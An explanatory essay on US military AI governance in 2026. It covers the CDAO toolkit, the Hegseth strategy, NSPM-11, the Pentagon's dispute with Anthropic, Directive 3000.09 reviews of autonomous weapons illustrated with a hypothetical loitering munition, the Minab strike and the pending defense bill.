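The example below shows how a team might use the toolkit on the hypothetical recognizer, which is right only 60% of the time in dust. The questions come from the CDAO, and the answers are made up.

1. The team asks how the system can fail and how to measure each kind of failure in realistic conditions. It finds the problem with dust.
2. It writes a "statement of concern", a sentence or two with an estimated impact and likelihood: in dust, the recognizer may label civilian vehicles as hostile.
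3. It chooses a remedy. When visibility drops below a set level, the recognizer stops giving labels and the operator decides alone. The toolkit asks whether there is a procedure for when automated decisions need human approval, and whether the team has clearly divided responsibilities between person and machine.
4. It sets a test for the remedy. The CDAO asks for benchmarks of success and failure, so the team might require the recognizer to hand over in at least 95 of 100 dusty trials.
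5. Once the system is in use, the team keeps monitoring it.

This is progress, because it turns a vague one-sentence duty to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" into a test that the recognizer can fail. The weakness is that failing does not by itself stop the project, since the CDAO states that the questions in the toolkit's risk guide are not "go/no-go criteria". If the recognizer handed over in only 80 trials, some other authority, such as a test office or a weapons review, would have to stop the project.

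The toolkit also includes a question about how each project will measure its own consistency with the principles. That makes it hard to check the claim in the CDAO's *Responsible AI* that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with the principles. The claim may be true, but a team's assessment of its own work, using measures it chose, is weak evidence for it.

### "Responsible AI" in the January 2026 strategy

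Secretary Pete Hegseth gave "responsible AI" a different meaning in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. A passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose makers' usage policies limit lawful military applications.

Hegseth directed the CDAO to "establish benchmarks for model objectivity", which were to become a primary criterion for buying models within 90 days. The CDAO also had to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. The Under Secretary of War for Acquisition and Sustainment had 180 days, until July 8, to "incorporate standard 'any lawful use' language" into every contract for AI services.

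The 2020 principles restrict what the Pentagon does with AI, regardless of who makes it. Hegseth's "clarification" mostly restricts what the Pentagon's suppliers may build into a model or write into a contract. The two are compatible but address different dangers. A model could pass an objectivity benchmark and still rank candidates for promotion unfairly because of old personnel records, which is the kind of harm the board had in mind. The benchmark would also have the problem described in the board's footnote, because someone has to choose the questions and decide which answers are objective.

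Other parts of the strategy affect the "reliable" principle. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release and listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute, which seems to include the toolkit and the principles. Hegseth openly accepted the trade-off, writing that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That could be right for software that summarizes documents, but it is much harder to defend for targeting, because test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next, and 30 days is a short time to repeat the tests.

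### The four terms of NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on AI in national security. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each quality.

| NSPM-11 term | Definition, paraphrased | Nearest 2020 principle |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | Reliable |
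| Robustness | Keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones | None, though the board's draft of "reliable" had the word |
| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives | None |
| Controllability | People can monitor the system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Governable |

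The new terms are clearer than the old ones, and "robustness" is more demanding. Under the 2020 text, a team could define the recognizer's use as "clear weather only" and satisfy the "reliable" principle without testing it in dust. NSPM-11's definition of "robustness" explicitly includes conditions outside the intended ones. "Steerability" suits language models, whose makers shape their behavior through training and instructions. But a steerable system can be steered toward bad objectives as easily as good ones. Another clause requires systems to operate within the law.

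"Traceable" has no counterpart among the four terms. A commander could monitor and correct a system without understanding how it works, and none of the definitions requires auditable documentation. The memorandum replaces "equitable" with a ban on AI that embeds "ideological bias", which is a different concern from unintended bias that harms people. It keeps part of "responsible", since commanders and agency heads remain accountable, but the sentence on accountability concerns duties on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not mention the use of force.

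The largest addition concerns vendors. Agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that service members depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year.

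This rule makes sense because a unit that loses its software in the middle of an operation is in trouble whether an enemy or a supplier caused the loss. But a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model could not shut the model down itself. It would have to persuade the government to act, and the government might be slower or have reasons to keep the system running.

### The dispute with Anthropic

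By the time Trump signed the memorandum, the Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over limits on how its models could be used. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. This account comes from the later appeals court opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

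The courts have disagreed about what followed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, calling the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that designating the company a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

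On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in a separate challenge under a 2018 law on government supply chain security. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it.

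### Who sets the limits

The department's first argument for the new policy is speed. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, thinks the Pentagon has historically used too little AI. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes him as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era". The administration also blames earlier policies for making the military dependent on single vendors.

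Another argument is democratic. NSPM-11 traces the public's trust in the military to a chain of command that runs from the democratic process through civilian leaders to the people who carry out the mission. On this view, Congress and the commander in chief should decide what the military may do with a lawful tool, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company.

Critics reply that "lawful" is less clear than it seems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls the new technical standard precise, but asks whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as "lawful." *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, is harsher, accusing the administration of paying "lip service"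 to constitutional rights and privacy. NSPM-11 also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject. According to Small Wars Journal, the new memorandum kept the earlier language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped the requirement for several layers of review before deployment.

The loss of review seems the more serious problem for trust. A system can be not good enough for a lawful use, and review before deployment is a chance to find that out. The argument about vendors also conflates two powers that the Pentagon could treat separately. A vendor that switches off a system during an operation endangers the people using it, but if the limits are agreed before purchase, the buyer can plan around them or go elsewhere. Vaguely worded limits could still cause a dispute at a critical moment.

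### Are the 2020 principles still in force?

The principles appear to remain in effect, as no public order has rescinded or revised them. Hegseth's January strategy does not name or revoke them. NSPM-11 rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", but the principles predate that memorandum by more than four years. A 2025 Department of Defense instruction on AI in public affairs still cites the 2020 and 2021 memos as policy. The Department of the Air Force still listed the 2021 and 2022 guidance on its website in March 2026, two months after the strategy. The Pentagon's 2020 announcement now carries a "historical collection" label, which marks the web page as old without cancelling the policy.

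Officials have orders to bring AI guidance into line with both the January strategy and NSPM-11, so these newer documents will probably take precedence where the 2020 principles conflict with them. The commitment to test systems throughout their lives is the most vulnerable to being overridden, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive testing rules that Congress has not written into law.

On June 8, 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would give the principles legal force for AI in weapons. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would require such AI to be consistent with the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", before the current administration took office. The Pentagon could still revise the principles but would have to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect.

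## How Directive 3000.09 reviews autonomous weapons

The Pentagon already checks autonomous weapons for consistency with the 2020 principles as part of an approval process that a project can fail. The process comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The reissue added the principles, a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

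### What counts as autonomous

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, however simple or sophisticated the software is:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
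- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon can still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and home in by itself. A specific target group is, for example, a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank doesn't qualify, so a weapon set to hit any tank of that model is autonomous.

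The boundary is less clear in battle. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical drone swarm that a brigade launches at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't specify whether drones that hunt down the tanks one by one are still attacking the group a person selected.

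The definitions also mix what a weapon can do with what its users intend. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Such a drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon because it "can" select targets, but its users intend it to attack only those an operator picks. For review, the drone's category depends on that intended use, so a change in orders could make the same drone count as autonomous. Commanders need approval to make that change.

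### Judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central rule is that these weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the earlier policy, and it isn't in the 2023 text either. The confusion extends to the Pentagon, where a department official cites the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

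The directive requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, which people can exercise before launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is broader than manual control. A 2018 government paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

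There is a good case for a flexible standard of human judgment, since the crew of a ship under attack by dozens of missiles may not have time to approve each interception, while the planners of a raid may have days. But the standard is hard to fail because nobody has defined the minimum judgment it requires. Some of the directive's other rules are firmer. For example, a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator.

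### The two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research and engineering chief joins them for the development review, and the acquisition and sustainment chief for the fielding review. This is what they must verify:

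| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training allow for it |
| Time, place and bystanders | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits and accounts for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in the environment, data and use |
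| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance, and developers have shown they can reprogram the system quickly |
| Interface | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| 2020 principles | Plans exist to ensure consistency | Deployment and use will be consistent |
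| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The directive gives no number for any of these items, so the reviewers decide what is acceptable. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and adds that this doesn't mean never engaging targets.

The directive also requires technologies and data sources to be "explainable by relevant personnel". This wording makes people responsible for explaining, so a weapon that can't generate explanations might still satisfy the rule if an engineer can explain its behavior.

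Under the directive, the CDAO monitors and evaluates the AI in these weapons and advises the secretary on it. With the research and engineering chief, it must turn the 2020 principles into "concrete, testable requirements". It issues guidance on testing AI and works with the testing officials on common tools. It sits on the working group that supports the reviewers but has no vote on approval. It reports to the research and engineering chief, who does vote on development, so its advice is less independent than it was before the 2025 reorganization.

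Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

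Exempt weapons still have to pass tests and legal reviews. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need". That waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate testing section, though the Barrier Removal Board could waive that section too.

### A munition that loses its radio link

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Suppose a company proposes one that can search a five-by-five-kilometer area for up to 40 minutes. An operator watches its camera feed and picks targets by radio. The enemy jams radios, so the company has to decide what the munition does when the link drops.

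| Response to a lost link (invented weapon) | Category | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks off and lands in an empty field | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Keeps attacking the missile launcher the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Picks a launcher from the particular battery the operator chose | Semi-autonomous, if the battery is still a discrete group | None |
| Picks any missile launcher it finds in the square | Autonomous | Both |

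Existing weapons already do some of this. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the data link. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, can reportedly select its own targets when jamming prevents an operator from controlling it.

The company chooses the last option in the table. The munition needs both reviews even if an operator controls it on most flights, because the rule covers weapons that have both operator-controlled and autonomous modes. It doesn't qualify for the exemptions for operator-supervised weapons, because it is built to attack and the operator can't stop it after the link is lost.

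At the development review, the company has to show where humans exercise judgment. It could reasonably answer that the commander chooses the square, the time limit and the type of target before launch, knowing what else is likely to be there. The munition must stay within those limits. A proof of the kind DARPA seeks in its CLARA program could establish that the software never orders an attack outside the square or after 40 minutes. The proof would assume that the munition's position reading is correct. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, the munition must break off when it can no longer determine its position, since it can't contact the operator.

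Bystanders are harder to deal with. Suppose the recognizer sometimes mistakes a crane truck for a launcher. Before the fielding review, testers run 300 trials in which they cut the link while a crane truck is in the square, and the munition never attacks it. If the trials are independent and representative, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of such attacks is below about 1%. But if only 20 of the trials took place in dust, they can be 95% confident only that the rate in dust is below about 14%. The reviewers could approve the munition for clear weather only or ask for more trials. Even at a 1% rate, a force that launched 500 munitions in similar settings could expect to hit about five crane trucks, and the directive leaves the reviewers to decide whether that is acceptable.

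Explanations could show testers that the recognizer reacts to a raised boom, which would tell them what other vehicles to try. An operator who has lost the link can't read an explanation, so evidence about operators has to cover what they do before launch. Experimenters could borrow from DARPA's studies of pilots and medics by giving trained operators realistic missions, some in dusty conditions, and counting how often they correctly decide not to launch. ASIMOV's benchmarks, if they work, would be relevant to the 2020 principles. The directive does not prescribe any of these methods, so reviewers would decide how much weight to give them.

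### Retraining after approval

Once the munition is in service, the enemy will start using decoys and the company will want to retrain the recognizer. The directive requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the weapon falls outside its approval. Switching from launchers to radar vans might well require a new review, while monthly retraining on new pictures of launchers might not. The directive doesn't define how much change is too much.

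Smaller changes still require testing, and testing can fall behind retraining. If the 300 trials take six weeks and the company retrains its model every four, each version is out of date before its trials end. The January 2026 strategy's 30-day target for new models makes this more likely. Two of the directive's requirements are also in tension, because developers must be able to reprogram a weapon rapidly and must test each change.

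The best reply is that testers don't need to repeat every test. The directive calls for automated tools and simulation, wherever feasible, to confirm that a change has not weakened critical safety features. That could work well for the time limit and the edges of the square, which a computer can check thousands of times overnight. Simulation is a less convincing test of whether the system can tell crane trucks from launchers in dust, unless the simulated dust closely resembles real dust. For that, it is safer to keep the old version in service until the new one has passed its trials, and to accept that the old version will misidentify some decoys in the meantime.

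### Accountability and secrecy

Human Rights Watch (2023) said the Pentagon was serious about having policies for these weapons, but called the directive an inadequate response to ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. Accountability would be difficult if, for example, the invented munition mistakenly destroyed a crane truck and killed the driver. The operator would have launched it in approved weather, the commander would have relied on approved tests, the reviewers would have accepted a risk of 1%, and the engineers would have met their specification. No human would have made the mistake, and everyone involved could show that they had followed the rules.

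One reply, from another 2018 US government paper, is that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is true, it is a strong reason to use such weapons, but it doesn't address who is accountable for a death. A better reply is that the directive requires people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to do so with care and under the laws of war, and that three senior officials must approve the risk in advance. Older weapons also malfunction without anyone being guilty of a crime. Still, approval by senior officials does little for accountability if nobody outside the Pentagon can find out what they approved.

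The public currently can't see much of how the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* concluded from the little public information available that the review had apparently never been used. The Pentagon was still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

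Congress gets more information than the public does. Recent laws require the secretary to report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver. Keeping technical details secret is reasonable, since an enemy who knows how a munition picks targets can fool it. But that reason doesn't apply to the number of weapons the Pentagon has reviewed or the number it has turned down. Without those figures, outsiders can judge the review only by its written rules.

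### The school in Minab

Early in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, a US strike hit a school in the town of Minab. It killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). US forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, and the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

The causes of the strike remain in dispute. NOTUS reports that the school was labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude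 at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

Whatever the cause, the senior reviews were not designed to catch it. Maven helps people choose targets, and a missile that flies to a target a person has chosen is at most semi-autonomous. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Just Security notes that AI in the Iran war automates or advises on steps before and after someone fires a weapon, which challenges rules that focus on the weapon itself.

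If the Pentagon decided that software that assigns targets counts as part of a weapon, Maven would probably still be exempt from the senior reviews, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "cuing potential targets to operators". But it would come under the rules on realistic testing, understandable interfaces and the 2020 principles. Those rules might help if operators relied on the software too much. They would help less if the problem was an old record, unless testers also checked whether the interface showed operators the age of the data.

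Human approval is a weak safeguard if people have little time to question what they approve. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September 16 hearing told Congress that human approval may not ensure control. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, which suggests why they said this. Many teams work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

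### The overdue revision

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Congress may learn of a change before the public does, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days and explain the reasons.

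In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version of the directive would prevent friendly fire and warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to trigger incidents. Other countries might then restrict US access to bases and airspace. Michael Horowitz, who led work on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability. That trust is reasonable up to a point, since soldiers don't want weapons that fail, but the military has to balance reliability against orders to move fast.

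The Pentagon is preparing for many more autonomous weapons. Under a November 30 memo, a new Autonomous Warfare Command is to begin initial operations on October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing the 2023 review process into law. Its draft of the annual defense bill, finished on June 10, 2026, is also more specific about "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safes that enable manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would track failures and near misses in a central repository. AI could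 not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee broadly favors autonomous weapons, and it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

The Barrier Removal Board could not override a review process set by statute. Requiring supervision could also change which weapons the Pentagon may build. The hypothetical munition, which chooses a target while out of contact, seems hard to reconcile with a duty to let people intervene, though much would depend on the final wording.

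The bill was still unfinished in mid-November. The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On November 12, Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Congress does not appear to have published a final text by early December.

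Under the current directive, the Pentagon's operational test office sets standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major programs and directs retesting when software changes. The Senate committee would also make it responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, but the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepts both proposals, the office will have far fewer people to catch gaps in testing, such as a munition that has had only 20 trials in dust.
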